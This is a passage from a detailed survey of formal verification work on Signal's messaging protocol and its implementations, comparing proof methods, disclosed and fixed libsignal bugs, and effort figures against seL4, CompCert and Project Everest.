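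The result covers forward secrecy and post-compromise security for the Double Ratchet, including messages that arrive out of order, against an attacker who can steal any key stored on a phone. Most of the work was finished before Signal added SPQR. A later extension of the model lets the attacker choose all of SPQR's keys, and the guarantees still hold. This extended result is a design-level counterpart to DeepMind's theorem that the Triple Ratchet is no weaker than the Double Ratchet.

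The study also found three attacks. ProVerif found one of them automatically, in the specification, which describes the ratchet in Python code, where the value None means "nothing here". Before Bob's phone has received anything, its record of Alice's latest ratchet key is None, and so is the chain key from which it derives keys for incoming messages. Normally Alice's first message contains a new ratchet key, and the phone runs a ratchet step before decrypting. But if an attacker sends a message whose ratchet key is None, the phone compares None with None, detects no change and skips the step. It then derives the message key from None, which anybody can do. The authors found no real program with this flaw, because the handshake normally sets up the first state differently.

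The other two attacks worked against libsignal. When a first message arrives, Bob's phone briefly creates a session state that contains the private half of his prekey. It should discard that state if the message does not decrypt. Instead, libsignal kept the state while it tried the message with Bob's other sessions, and if one of them worked, it saved everything, including the new state. An attacker could cause this by attaching the opening of one session to a message from another. The prekey then stayed on the phone after Bob's app had supposedly deleted it. Someone who later stole it could recompute old session secrets, but only for sessions without a one-time curve prekey, and only if Kyber turned out to be insecure. This looks very much like the unsafe saved session that DeepMind's researchers later put back into their test copy.

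The remaining attack exploits a quirk of Signal's elliptic curve. Every public key has an equivalent key that gives the same result in a Diffie–Hellman exchange with an honest key. libsignal refused to process the same temporary key twice, but it accepted the equivalent key. An attacker could therefore replay Alice's first message with the equivalent key and make Bob's phone open a duplicate session with the same secret. The duplicate keeps an old key that the real session has already replaced, and whoever steals it can read messages that forward secrecy should protect. The attack affected sessions that used no one-time keys, and a dishonest server can force this condition at any time.

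ProVerif showed that an unconfirmed state or a repeated secret would be dangerous, and the researchers then found these two problems by reading libsignal's code to check whether either could occur. They reported the saved-state bug at the end of March 2025 and the replay in September 2025, and Signal's developers fixed each within about a week.

Both bugs lie either where the ratchet meets the handshake or in the part of Signal that manages sessions, and the proof does not fully cover either area. When the authors joined the ratchet to PQXDH, the model grew so large that they had to restrict it to one session, leave out one-time curve prekeys and allow fewer thefts. The model does not include the management of several sessions.

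In 2023, Cremers, Jacomme and Naska modelled Signal's session handling in the symbolic tool Tamarin, using a simplified ratchet. They found that a single session recovers from a key theft but the conversation as a whole may not, because the ratchet makes stolen keys useless only for the session they came from. If Mallory copies Alice's identity key on Tuesday, the old session recovers on Wednesday, but Mallory can still open a new session with Bob in Alice's name.

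### Machine time, working time and publication time

In the Double Ratchet study, computing time, human effort and elapsed time differed widely. ProVerif needs about 41 minutes to prove the standard version, 40 of them for post-compromise security. The researchers, who were experts in the tool, needed "several person-months". Their paper appeared in April 2026, 26 months after their first report to Signal in February 2024.

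Small changes to a model can also greatly change computing time. Signal's documentation describes an option, unused by the app, to encrypt the counters attached to each message. With that option switched on, ProVerif took 22 hours to verify post-compromise security, and the authors had to assume that certain Diffie–Hellman keys could not be stolen. Without that assumption, the program ran out of memory.

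The Verifpal result from February 2026 required only machine time. Symbolic Software's *Verifpal Verifies Signal Across Three Messages* checks six goals, secrecy and authentication for each of three messages. If Alice and Bob already have each other's genuine identity keys, five of the six hold. The exception is the authentication of Alice's first message, a known limitation of X3DH. In a second run, where the attacker can replace the identity keys, all six fail. This shows how much the guarantees depend on genuine identity keys, which DeepMind's theorems also assume.

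Verifpal now finishes in minutes partly because it searches less. It tries replacing one value in the protocol, then two and three at once, and skips any group with too many combinations. It tries all the values together only if there are at most 50,000 combinations. In an example from the post, four values have 2, 7, 7 and 527 possible replacements, which makes 51,646 combinations, so Verifpal would skip that search. A "pass" therefore means it found no attack within its limits. That is fine for a teaching tool, but it is weaker than a ProVerif theorem, and the post's phrase "fully verify" overstates it.

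*From Specs to Apps* (Said and Morio, 2026) models both Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web, and gives the clearest figure for working time. The WhatsApp part took three person-weeks, including the model, the changes needed to observe the app, and the experiments. Tamarin then checked the main WhatsApp properties in 77 seconds and Signal's in 53. Some of that time went on rechecking proofs constructed by hand, so the figures do not measure how long those proofs took to find. The theorems are also modest, covering authentication and the secrecy of the first root key but not the forward secrecy of individual messages.

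| Analysis | Authors | Length | Machine time | Reported working time | Public dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohn-Gordon and colleagues | 5 | 70 pages | none | – | Oct 2016 to Oct 2020 |
| Alwen and colleagues | 3 | 30 pages | none | – | 2019 |
| Bhargavan and colleagues | 4 | 18 pages | – | "within a month" of PQXDH's publication | Oct 2023 to Aug 2024 |
| Cheval and colleagues | 3 | 19 pages, 16 auxiliary theorems | 41 minutes | several person-months | Feb 2024 to Apr 2026 |
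| Symbolic Software | – | three-message model | minutes | – | Feb 2026 |
| Said and Morio | 4 | 14 protocol rules for Signal, 15 for WhatsApp | 53 and 77 seconds | three person-weeks (WhatsApp) | Sept 2026 |

All the working times in the table are well under one person-year. If "years" fairly describes earlier work on Signal, it must refer to publication dates or to proofs about code.

### Where the program departs from the design

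The PQXDH analysis found mistakes in the specification that the app did not share. The saved-state bug, by contrast, was in libsignal and not in the specification. Since January 2024 at the latest, Kret and Schmidt's specification has required Bob to abort and delete the session secret if the first message does not decrypt, but libsignal did not do this until the spring of 2025.

Bhargavan (2024) made the same distinction in a talk about the PQXDH work, *High Assurance Post Quantum Cryptography*. After presenting the security theorems, Bhargavan asked whether Signal's implementation was secure and discussed a timing flaw in widely used code for ML-KEM, the standardised form of Kyber. Signal used some of that code. The PQXDH theorems could not have revealed the flaw because their models leave out timing.

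Said and Morio tried to narrow the gap between model and code without proving anything about the code. They recorded the cryptographic operations and network messages of the running apps, and a monitoring program checked whether their model allowed each one. The first comparison failed because their model was based on the 2023 model by Cremers and colleagues, which goes straight from the root key to the first message, whereas Signal Desktop performs a Diffie–Hellman step in between. The corrected model accepted all the recorded runs. The monitor also detected that the researchers had deliberately removed a signature check, but it missed a secret key hidden in the text of a chat message because the model treats that text as a single opaque item. It can check only what the app does during monitored runs, so it cannot find mistakes in code that no test runs.

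## Earlier and parallel proofs about Signal's code

Unlike monitoring, a proof about a program covers every run. Since at least 2017, researchers have worked on such proofs for programs that implement Signal's protocol. At first they wrote the programs themselves, because the code in Signal's own apps was too hard to analyse.

### New programs written for the prover

In 2017, Kobeissi, Bhargavan and Blanchet complained in *Automated Verification for Secure Messaging Protocols and their Implementations* that the most recent analysis of Signal was already out of date because the protocol had newer versions. They wanted a model that a developer could regenerate after every change, so they extracted it from the program itself.

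The program was a variant of Signal's protocol written in ProScript, a restricted form of JavaScript that they had designed for this purpose. ProScript has no loops or recursion, and its functions take the current session state and return a new one instead of altering stored data. These restrictions let a compiler translate the program almost line by line into ProVerif's language. An `if` stays an `if`, an assignment becomes a definition, and a call to the encryption library becomes the symbolic model's perfect encryption. Cryptocat, a desktop messenger with thousands of users that one of the three authors maintained, adopted the program.

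ProVerif verified confidentiality, authenticity, forward secrecy and recovery from a stolen session state for an exchange of two secret messages. It also found two attacks. If Mallory steals Bob's signed prekey, she can pose as Alice to Bob, the same weakness that Cohn-Gordon and colleagues had to exclude from their theorem. If a session uses no one-time prekey, Mallory can replay Alice's first message. The authors proposed that Bob's phone remember the temporary keys it has already seen. In 2025 the replay attack on libsignal got past such a check by sending an equivalent key.

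ProVerif took about four minutes to check the secrecy of one message when Alice always started the session. It took more than 29 hours to check authenticity once Alice, Bob and Mallory could each start and answer sessions. Kobeissi and colleagues did not report how long the human work took.

The weak point is the translation, because nobody had proved that the compiler preserves a program's meaning. The authors warned that proofs about the model "do not necessarily imply proof of the source code", though they had compared programs with their models by eye and found the compiler quite reliable. Their computational proof is further from the code. They rewrote the model by hand for CryptoVerif and limited it to one message, because the games became too large with more. They also avoided the problem of Signal's dual-purpose identity key by giving each person two keys, which added 32 bytes.

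Said and Morio note that this program also differs from Signal's in that it handles one session at a time, does not support several devices, and never replaces a session or replenishes its prekeys. Kobeissi and colleagues put the actual Signal Desktop code at 39,000 lines, some compiled from C and some taken from third-party libraries, and thought that even separating it into components would be hard.

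Two later projects connected proofs more closely to code. In 2019 Protzenko, Beurdouche, Merigoux and Bhargavan published LibSignal\*, an implementation of Signal's protocol in F\*, a programming language and proof assistant. They proved that it makes no memory errors and matches their specification, then compiled it to WebAssembly, a low-level format that web browsers run. They did not verify the compiler by machine, but they wrote out its translation rules and kept it to a few thousand lines so that people could audit it.

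In 2021 Bhargavan and six colleagues added security proofs with DY\*, a framework for symbolic proofs about executable F\* code. Their main example was Signal, with code based on the 2019 implementation. DY\* keeps a log of everything that happens in a run. The proof shows that every function preserves a certain condition on that log, so if the condition holds at the start, it holds after any number of steps. This established forward secrecy and post-compromise security for conversations of any length, whereas the 2017 analysis had stopped at two messages. But like LibSignal\*, the verified code was a new program, not the library inside Signal's apps.

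### Proofs that run with every change

With SPQR, Signal attached proofs to code it was about to send to users. Connell and Schmidt write that Signal's developers implemented around a dozen candidate protocols and modelled them in ProVerif as they went. Bhargavan (2025) explains in *Helping Secure Signal's Post-Quantum Transition* that the verification company Cryspen helped write the first models, and Signal's engineers then maintained them through a series of redesigns. They chose ProVerif because the engineers found it easy to read and it gave quick answers without guidance.

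For the Rust code, the partners used hax, a tool that translates Rust into F\*. Every time a developer submits a change, Signal's build system runs hax again and F\* rechecks the proofs. These establish three things:

- core parts of the code compute the right results
- functions respect their stated conditions on inputs and outputs
- the code never panics

A Rust program panics, meaning it stops abruptly, when it tries, for example, to read the eleventh item in a list of ten. Signal's developers also make the app stop on purpose if a condition they believe always holds turns out to be false. The proof shows that this never happens. If a change breaks a proof, the build fails, and Connell and Schmidt report that the repair is usually as simple as adding a condition or returning an error for an out-of-range value.

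None of these F\* theorems involves an attacker. The security results are about the ProVerif models, and the link between a model and the Rust code is that Signal's developers wrote the two to look alike so that a person can compare them. If a later change made the program reuse an old secret without panicking, F\* might accept the change, and ProVerif would still verify a model of the earlier version.

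Signal's announcement says that SPQR's "code has been formally verified", which is too broad. Bhargavan writes that the proofs cover only the core of the new code and that verifying all of Signal's code is "still some distance away". Neither account gives the length of the proofs or the time they took.

The SPQR work still covers some things DeepMind's does not. Cryspen wrote the ML-KEM code that SPQR calls, and proved that it computes the right results and that secrets do not affect which instructions it executes or which memory addresses it uses. Connell and Schmidt also report that SPQR's design provably recovers from a key theft even if the attacker has a quantum computer. DeepMind did not prove this property for the code.

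### Checking the apps themselves

The monitoring study by Said and Morio, published in September 2026, examines the apps people use, which the other projects leave out. One was an early test version of Signal Desktop 8.4, running libsignal 0.88.1. Its code is public, so the researchers added logging to the relevant functions. WhatsApp Web's source code is not public, so they used a browser's developer tools to replace its cryptographic functions with versions that keep a log. They could find these functions because many of the names in the compressed code resemble those in WhatsApp's white paper.

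If the monitor accepts a whole log, an earlier theorem about the tool guarantees that the model has a matching run, so any property proved in Tamarin for all runs of the model also holds for this run of the app. The guarantee depends on complete logging, because the monitor would not detect data that the app sent through an uninstrumented function.

To create unusual situations, the researchers had a program choose actions at random, such as sending several messages in a row or writing to a device that had lost its session. One Signal trace contained 995 sent or received items and 35,040 log entries, and the monitor accepted all of it. Monitoring added about 0.3 milliseconds to the 2.8 milliseconds Signal Desktop takes to prepare a message, so developers could run it during testing.

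The study also found that Signal sends read receipts through the Double Ratchet, while WhatsApp Web does not. A receipt can therefore trigger a new Diffie–Hellman exchange in Signal but not in WhatsApp, so a Signal session may recover sooner after a theft. The researchers found no attack based on this difference. But the version of WhatsApp Web they examined also lacked PQXDH, which is another reason not to extend DeepMind's result to WhatsApp.

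Nobody has yet proved anything comparable to DeepMind's theorems about every run of a complete app.

### Signal Shot

Signal Shot is the closest parallel to DeepMind's project, with the same target and proof language. Two nonprofits, the Beneficial AI Foundation and the Lean FRO, announced it in Paris on 20 April 2026. The Lean FRO employs 20 engineers to develop Lean. Cryspen's *Software Verification in Lean* (2026) calls Signal Shot a challenge to the community to verify the protocol and the app. In a talk that June, Lean's developers named Signal as a third partner, represented by Rolfe Schmidt, and described the narrower goal of verifying the protocol and its Rust implementation. That goal fits the published plan better, since none of the plan's stages deals with the app around the library.

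Tegmark (2026), in *Open tools and standards for scaling software verification*, sets out the stages:

- **1A:** describe the protocols and their attackers in Lean and establish security properties for PQXDH, the Double Ratchet, SPQR and others.
- **1B:** translate functions from libsignal and SPQR into Lean and prove that each does what it should.
- **2:** connect the protocol proofs to the functions.
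- **3A:** cover session management.
- **3B:** cover the protocols in combination.

Stage 2 would supply the link that the SPQR work leaves to human readers. Stage 3A matters because the saved-state and replay bugs that Signal fixed in 2025 both involved session handling.

For stage 1B the project relies on Aeneas, a tool that turns Rust into Lean functions. Tegmark gives an example from curve25519-dalek, a Rust library for elliptic-curve arithmetic. The numbers are too large for one 64-bit register, so the library splits each into five parts:

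value(a) = a₀ + 2⁵¹·a₁ + 2¹⁰²·a₂ + 2¹⁵³·a₃ + 2²⁰⁴·a₄

One function makes the parts smaller without changing what the number stands for. Its theorem states that

value(output) ≡ value(input) (mod p), where p = 2²⁵⁵ − 19

and that each part of the output stays below a fixed limit. Without the limit, a later multiplication could overflow and give a wrong key. DeepMind's theorems take arithmetic of this kind for granted.

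People write the specifications in Signal Shot, and AI agents may write the proofs. Lean checks that the proofs are correct, but people also check that they are readable, easy to maintain and fast, because developers will have to repair them whenever the code changes. People could not check 6.5 million lines this way.

The organisers expected a lot from AI. In *Why Lean?*, de Moura (2026) told a meeting before the launch that the barrier was no longer AI capability but "platform readiness". As evidence, de Moura cited a general-purpose AI that had converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompression always recovers the original data. DeepMind's result seven months later supports the point about capability. Lean's developers were still working on the platform. In June they said that verifying something as large as Signal would be "too slow and painful" without a new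 framework for handling thousands of small proof tasks.

Signal Shot has published only early work so far. Braga's Lean version of X3DH and PQXDH, which follows the analysis by Bhargavan and colleagues, belongs to stage 1A and includes security definitions. For stage 1B, the April slides list small functions, such as addition and multiplication in the code that splits SPQR's keys into pieces, and include a call for volunteers to help fill in specifications and proofs. The June talk describes the tools but reports no completed stage. The project does not seem to have published a progress report in November or a response to DeepMind.

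The two groups had ties. Tegmark lists Samuel Schlesinger of Google as a Signal Shot collaborator, almost certainly the same person as the Sam Schlesinger of Google who co-wrote the DeepMind paper. Chaudhuri and Kohli also sit with de Moura on the steering committee of CSLib, a Lean library for computer science that Signal Shot uses. DeepMind's team probably knew Signal Shot's plans when it started its own project.

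### Source code and machine code compared

If Signal Shot succeeds, it will prove less than DeepMind did in one respect, because its theorems will be about Rust source. Anyone relying on them will have to trust the Rust compiler. They will also have to trust Aeneas, because a mistake in its translation could make Lean verify a slightly different program.

Aeneas also handles only safe Rust. Programmers can mark a passage as unsafe, which switches off some of the compiler's memory checks. Lean's developers attribute about two thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software to such passages, and a separate team at Google is building a Lean tool for unsafe code. DeepMind's method applies to both safe and unsafe passages because it works on machine code, where the distinction doesn't exist.

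The main advantage of source-level proof is that it is easy to reuse. Signal's Android, iOS and desktop apps all contain code compiled from the same Rust library, so one theorem about the source would apply to all of them if each compiler translated it correctly, whereas DeepMind's theorems cover only one build. Source-level proofs are also simpler. Aeneas turns a function that modifies memory into one that takes a value and returns a new value, so the proof doesn't need to track addresses.

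DeepMind's result therefore doesn't make Signal Shot redundant. An ideal proof would combine the two, with security theorems about the source code and a proof that each compiled app behaves as the source specifies.

### Whether DeepMind was first

DeepMind claims to be first with AI and first by any method, but reports differ in which claims they include. According to anoni.net, the announcement calls the project the team's first use of AI to verify the code of a widely deployed cryptographic protocol, and adds that nobody had formally verified the implementation of a widely deployed protocol like Signal by any method before. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* reports only the second claim, with the words "with or without AI".

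The second claim is too broad as worded. If any program that carries out the protocol counts as an implementation, LibSignal\* was a verified implementation of Signal's protocol in 2019, and Project Everest researchers had done similar work for TLS, the protocol that protects web traffic. If only the program people use counts, Signal was already shipping code with machine-checked proofs in October 2025, although those proofs covered only part of the program and did not establish security.

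Chaudhuri and colleagues are more precise in the technical paper, where they call their theorems the first "connecting protocol-level security guarantees to the unmodified code" of a widely used implementation. That description requires a theorem about security, a proof that ties it to the code, and code that people already use.

| Work | Code | What the proofs establish | Link to the code |
|---|---|---|---|
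| Kobeissi and colleagues, 2017 | new, used in Cryptocat | security of short exchanges | automatic translation, not proved correct |
| LibSignal\*, 2019 | new | memory safety, agreement with a specification | proof about the F\* source |
| DY\*, 2021 | new | security over any number of rounds | proof about the F\* source |
| SPQR, 2025 | Signal's own | no panics, correctness of core parts; security of the design only | translation by hax; people compare design and code |
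| Said and Morio, 2026 | Signal Desktop and WhatsApp Web, with logging | authentication and secrecy of the first root key | monitoring of recorded runs |
| DeepMind, 2026 | libsignal and SPQR, called by a harness | security of one-to-one messaging | proof about the machine code |

None of the earlier projects in the table meets all three conditions, so the paper's claim holds for Signal. The claim is less certain for other widely used protocols. In their survey, Said and Morio mention work by Arquint and colleagues that ties program proofs to Tamarin models, which is the same kind of connection. They add that such methods work on small examples but take more effort as the program grows. An earlier result at libsignal's scale is therefore unlikely but possible.

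WIRED, quoted by Schneier, more modestly described the DeepMind work as "further independent validation" of the cryptography. The project was more independent than the SPQR work, in which Signal's engineers maintained the models themselves. But nobody outside Google seems to have repeated the DeepMind verification yet. Anoni.net looked for a reproduction and had found none by 14 November, four days after the announcement.

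## Large verification projects led by people

DeepMind's claim about years of expert work would probably remind specialists first of the operating-system kernel seL4, the compiler CompCert, and Project Everest, a Microsoft programme to rebuild the software behind secure web connections. The teams behind these projects published fuller accounts than most of the people who analysed Signal, so their accounts are the best guide to what "years" might mean.

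### What the seL4 team proved

A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so one mistake in it can undermine every program on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel, a kernel kept small by moving jobs such as running device drivers into ordinary programs. It has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used Isabelle, a proof assistant comparable to Lean, to prove that the C code meets its specification.

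The team worked with three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification describes the effect of each system call, a request from a program to the kernel. The executable specification, which a translator generated from a working prototype in the programming language Haskell, adds the data structures and algorithms. The third is the C code that people run.

The proof connects each description to the next more detailed one through a relation R. R(σ, s) means that state σ of the more abstract description and state s of the more detailed one represent the same situation. For every operation, the team showed:

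if R(σ, s) holds and the detailed version can move from s to s′, then the abstract version can move from σ to some σ′ for which R(σ′, s′) holds

The C code therefore cannot do anything the abstract specification does not allow, however many operations it performs. The proof also shows that the kernel never crashes and that every system call finishes, whatever calls a malicious program makes.

The seL4 proof assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware work correctly. The team also left out the 1,200 lines that start the kernel, so Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, puts the verified part at 7,500 lines of C. As in any such proof, the specification could be wrong, but it is a third of the size of the C code and much easier to reason about.

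### Where the 20 person-years went

The proof comes to about 200,000 lines of Isabelle, including libraries and lines that tools generated, and it took about 20 person-years. Klein and colleagues break the effort down in unusual detail:

| Work | Person-years | Lines of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Designing and programming the kernel, including the Haskell prototype | 2.2 (on top of the 20) | – |
| Building proof tools, libraries and a mathematical account of C | about 9 | – |
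| Design proof: the executable specification matches the abstract one | 8 | about 110,000 |
| C proof: the C code matches the executable specification | under 3 | about 55,000 |

Trustworthy Systems gives a total of about 25 person-years, including design and documentation, which is slightly more than the sum of these items. Members of the team had already described the Haskell prototype at a workshop in 2006, so the project took at least three calendar years.

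A later project could reuse most of what the nine person-years of tool-building produced. Klein and colleagues expected to verify another kernel of this kind in 6 person-years, or 8 including its design and programming. Under a standard cost model, the same kernel without any proof would take 4 person-years. They also cited an industry rule of thumb under which certifying seL4 to a high security standard would have cost $87 million, while providing far less assurance than the proof did. Klein and colleagues invented the method, so a team that had to learn it first would probably need more than 6 person-years.

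The C proof took relatively little effort because the design proof had already dealt with most of the hard questions. About 80% of the effort on the design proof, or more than six person-years, went into invariants, which are statements about the kernel's data that hold before and after every operation.

Reusing memory is a good example. seL4 may put a block of memory to a new use only if nothing still refers to the objects in it. Searching the whole memory for such references would be slow, so the kernel checks a single pointer. It controls access through capabilities, tokens that give a program the right to use an object, and keeps them in a tree that records which capability came from which. If the capability for the block has no children in the tree, the kernel reuses the block. In simplified form, the justification is:

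1. Any object that refers to other objects has a capability pointing to it somewhere in memory.
2. If an object lies inside the block, every capability pointing to it descends from the block's own capability.
3. The block's capability has no children, so no capability points to an object inside the block. By step 1, no object in the block refers to anything.
4. Whenever one object refers to another, the other contains a reference that leads back to it. Since the objects in the block contain no references at all, nothing outside can refer to them.

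Apart from the deductions, these statements are invariants. The team had to think of them and then prove that every operation in the kernel keeps them true, even operations that have nothing to do with reusing memory. Klein and colleagues proved over 150 invariants, most of them connected to others. They mention that a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, also found that invariants dominated the work when it tried to verify a version of Unix in the late 1970s. In five person-years, that team finished 90% of the specification but only 20% of the proofs.

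Some of the proof time went into debugging. The design proof led to about 500 changes in the two specifications, roughly half of them related to bugs in the algorithms or the design. Before the C proof began, students using the kernel and other developers starting to adapt it to a different processor had found 16 defects in the code. The C proof revealed another 144, most of them simple slips. For instance, the hardware returns 0xFF when no interrupt is waiting, but one line of C compared the result with zero.

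### What a change to the kernel cost

The kernel kept changing while the team was verifying it. The effort needed to repair the proof depended on how much code a change touched, how many invariants it affected and how local it was. After local, low-level changes, such as optimisations that did not alter the kernel's visible behaviour, repairing the proof always took little effort, roughly in proportion to the size of the change.

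A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to design and program, and less than a person-week to verify. Adding interrupts, page tables and address spaces took several person-months to build and 1.5 to 2 person-years to verify. This verification time was about a third of what the team had spent on verification up to then, and most of it went into new invariants, which the whole kernel had to preserve.

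A change to how capabilities worked took the most work for its size. To make replies to messages more efficient, the team introduced a capability that a program could use once to reply, and that the kernel created and deleted on the fly. This affected less than 5% of the code. But creating and deleting capabilities was safe only under conditions that the kernel had so far controlled carefully, and some of these did not hold in the new situations. The team had to change invariants and prove them again for the whole kernel, which took about a person-year.

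Klein and colleagues add that one common kind of change no longer occurs once a kernel has been verified: fixing implementation bugs.

### From C to machine code

The 2009 proof still assumed that the compiler was correct. In 2013, Sewell, Myreen and Klein removed that assumption in *Translation Validation for a Verified OS Kernel* by proving that the compiled kernel behaves as the C code specifies. This is the human-led work closest to DeepMind's level of proof, since it also covers ARM machine code from a standard compiler. The program was much smaller, with 11,736 instructions compiled from about 9,500 lines of C, compared with about 140,000 instructions in the DeepMind project.

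They also compiled seL4 with CompCert, which comes with its own proof, but found the result unsatisfactory. CompCert's proof defines the meaning of C in the proof assistant Coq, seL4's defines it in Isabelle, and nobody had shown that the two definitions agree. Sewell and colleagues therefore used gcc, an ordinary compiler, and checked what it had produced for this one program. The method has three steps:

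1. Isabelle and a separate tool turn each C function into a graph. Its nodes are calculations and decisions, and its arrows show what happens next.
2. Another proof assistant, HOL4, uses a detailed model of the ARM processor to work out what the machine instructions do. A tool then puts the result into the same kind of graph.
3. Two automatic solvers look for a case in which the machine code does something that the C function does not allow. If they can show that there is none, the two match.

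Loops make the last step difficult because a solver cannot check an unlimited number of rounds. Suppose a C loop runs exactly four times and the compiler replaces it with four copies of its contents. The tool uses the solver to confirm that the C loop can never reach a fifth round, and then only has to compare the four rounds with the four copies.

If the number of rounds varies, the tool looks for one point in the C loop and one in the machine code that the two programs reach in step, then proves by induction that their variables match every time. The search is largely trial and error. For 33 of the 43 loops the first promising candidate worked, but one loop took 84 attempts.

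At a low level of compiler optimisation, the tool matched 234 of 260 functions and skipped the other 26. Most of these directly control the hardware, and the 2009 proof had not covered them either. The matching took 59 minutes on one processor core, and the proofs in HOL4 took another six to eight hours. At the higher level that seL4 normally uses, the tool matched only 145 of 225 functions, because the compiler had rearranged the code too much. The fully verified version was therefore 15 to 20% slower than the usual one.

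Sewell and colleagues do not say how much human work this took. It must have been far easier than proving the kernel correct from its machine code alone, because the solvers could use what the earlier proof had established, such as the fact that the C code never follows an invalid pointer. The researchers also made small changes to the kernel's source code where the tool had trouble, whereas DeepMind left libsignal unmodified.

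By 2013 the team had also proved security properties of seL4, including non-interference, which concerns whether information can flow between programs that should be isolated. The new step extended these properties to the machine code. *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, by Klein, Andronick and colleagues, describes this step alongside proofs about access control and a faster route for messages between programs. Security theorems about compiled code are therefore much older than AlphaProof Code. DeepMind's claim to be first is about cryptographic protocols, so seL4 does not contradict it.

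The 2013 result has a weak point: no single proof assistant checked all of it. HOL4 handled the instructions and Isabelle handled the C code, but the comparison relied on a separate tool and its solvers. Readers therefore don't have to trust the compiler, but they do have to trust that tool. In *Formal Replay of Translation Validation for Highly Optimised C*, Sewell (2014) tried to repeat the comparison inside Isabelle. The theory was ready, but the example proof was still incomplete. By contrast, Lean's kernel checks all of DeepMind's proofs.

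### CompCert

Checking the compiler's output has to be done again for each program. The alternative is to prove the compiler itself correct, so that the result covers every program it translates. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler* (2009), did this for CompCert, which translates a large subset of C into assembly language for PowerPC processors, a type popular in aircraft. In outline, the theorem is:

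if CompCert translates a program S into C, and S has behaviour B, and B is not an error, then C also has behaviour B

Here C is the compiled code. A program's behaviour includes whether it finishes and what it exchanges with the outside world. If the program makes an error, such as reading past the end of an array, the theorem does not apply.

Leroy points out that a compiler that rejected every program would also satisfy CompCert's theorem, much as a messaging program that discarded every message would satisfy DeepMind's. So ordinary testing has to show that a verified compiler is useful. On a small set of test programs, CompCert's output ran on average 7% slower than code gcc compiled at a low optimisation level and 12% slower than code it compiled at a higher one.

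CompCert took 42,000 lines of Coq and about 3 person-years of work over five calendar years. It kept growing afterwards. *Verifying a compiler* (Leroy, 2011) gives 50,000 lines and 4 person-years. *Formal Verification of Compilers*, a set of lecture slides from Hasp Project, gives about 100,000 lines and 6 person-years as of 2018.

Leroy breaks down the lines by task, but not the 3 person-years. The compiler's algorithms take up 14% of the lines, definitions of the programming languages 10%, and the correctness proof the remaining 76%. The definitions were hard to write despite their small share. Sandrine Blazy, who also worked on CompCert, told ETAPS, a group of European software conferences, that a first challenge had been to define a realistic meaning for C programs and reason about it in Coq.

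CompCert translates a program in 14 passes, and for each pass somebody had to find the right relation between the program before and after it. This resembles finding invariants for seL4. One pass assigns a program's temporary values to the processor's registers. A program may have hundreds of temporary values and a processor has only a few dozen registers, so values have to share. The obvious relation is that each temporary value r equals the contents of its register φ(r). But this fails as soon as two values share a register, because the second overwrites the first. The relation that works applies only to values the program still needs:

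R(r) = R′(φ(r)) for every r that the program may still read before replacing it

R gives the values before the pass, and R′ gives the contents of the registers after it. Leroy writes that once this relation was in place, the rest was "a routine case inspection".

The same pass chooses registers with a complicated method that would have been hard to prove correct. Leroy avoided that proof by leaving the method unverified and having CompCert run a small verified check afterwards that no two conflicting values share a register. If the check fails, CompCert stops. Lean's kernel similarly checks proofs regardless of how they were produced.

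CompCert probably needed so much less work than seL4 because its parts are easier to separate. Each pass has its own theorem, with 1,500 to 3,000 lines of specification and proof, and the theorems combine into one about the whole compiler. In seL4, every operation has to preserve every invariant. Leroy also wrote the verified parts of the compiler directly in Coq, so he didn't have to connect a separate C program to the proof.

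CompCert's parser, assembler and linker were still unverified in 2009, as were the tools that turn its Coq code into a runnable program. Later tests suggest that it matters which parts were proved. Sewell and colleagues cite a study that found 325 previously unknown defects in 11 C compilers. Five of the defects it found were in CompCert, all in its unverified front end. The seL4 website quotes the same study as reporting that tests using about six years of processor time had found no case in which CompCert produced wrong code.

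### Project Everest

Project Everest is the closest of the three to Signal in subject. It dealt with HTTPS, the system behind secure web connections, and the TLS protocol inside it. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) looks back on the work nine years after it began.

Microsoft Research started the project with Inria and Carnegie Mellon University in 2016. The five-year plan was to write verified replacements for the cryptographic functions, the code that reads website certificates, TLS and the HTTPS layer above it. At the start, 25 researchers and engineers said they wanted to take part, though not all to the same extent. The retrospective names 64 people who co-wrote a paper or built core infrastructure. It gives no total in person-years, and we can't work one out from the head counts because they include people who contributed only a little.

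The team's cryptographic code is now in Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python. The team also built EverParse, a tool that generates verified code for reading data formats. Since 2021, this code has protected Microsoft's Azure cloud by checking the headers of every network message that enters or leaves the virtual network. The cryptographic library also comes with proofs about basic side channels, which DeepMind's theorems don't cover.

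In 2025 the collection had about 1.3 million lines of F\*, a language the team developed alongside its programs. That figure includes programs, specifications and libraries as well as proofs, and people had continued to work on the code after the project wound down. The largest part, the cryptographic library HACL\*, has about 245,000 lines of source, from which tools generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly. These counts leave out much of the proof, because F\* passes most of what it has to prove to an automatic solver. The solver proves about 622,000 statements in each full rebuild, which takes about two hours.

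The team did not finish the part of its work that most resembles DeepMind's project. It wanted to prove that its C code for the TLS handshake, in which two computers agree on keys, was cryptographically secure. It completed such proofs for the record layer, which encrypts the data afterwards. For the handshake, it wrote a complete TLS program and a detailed security proof on paper but never connected the two.

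The retrospective gives several reasons. The team wanted to prove the security of the design and the correctness of the code in a single step. This required understanding the TLS standard, low-level programming, several styles of proof in F\* and the cryptographic argument, but "no one person in the team was expert in all of this", and teaching one another took a lot of effort. The team thinks it might have made better progress by first relating the code to a simpler model and then proving the model secure, which is how Signal Shot has divided its work. Priorities also shifted, partly towards QUIC, a newer protocol that was not in the original plan.

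The unfinished handshake is therefore good evidence that such proofs are hard for people, but it doesn't show how long they take. Other researchers have since proved the security of Bert13, a new TLS program in Rust. They used the Everest team's paper proof and divided the work among several proof tools.

### What took the Everest team longest

The retrospective lists several tasks that took months or years, and many of them had little to do with cryptography. It does not rank tasks by working time.

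Improving F\* took a significant part of the project's resources. The language was young in 2016, and nobody had yet used it on this scale. Changes to it broke existing proofs. For a time in 2017 and 2018, the HACL\* developers stayed on an old version, and catching up later took them nearly a year. The team also developed a better way to reason about memory, but by then it had too much code in the old style to convert all of it.

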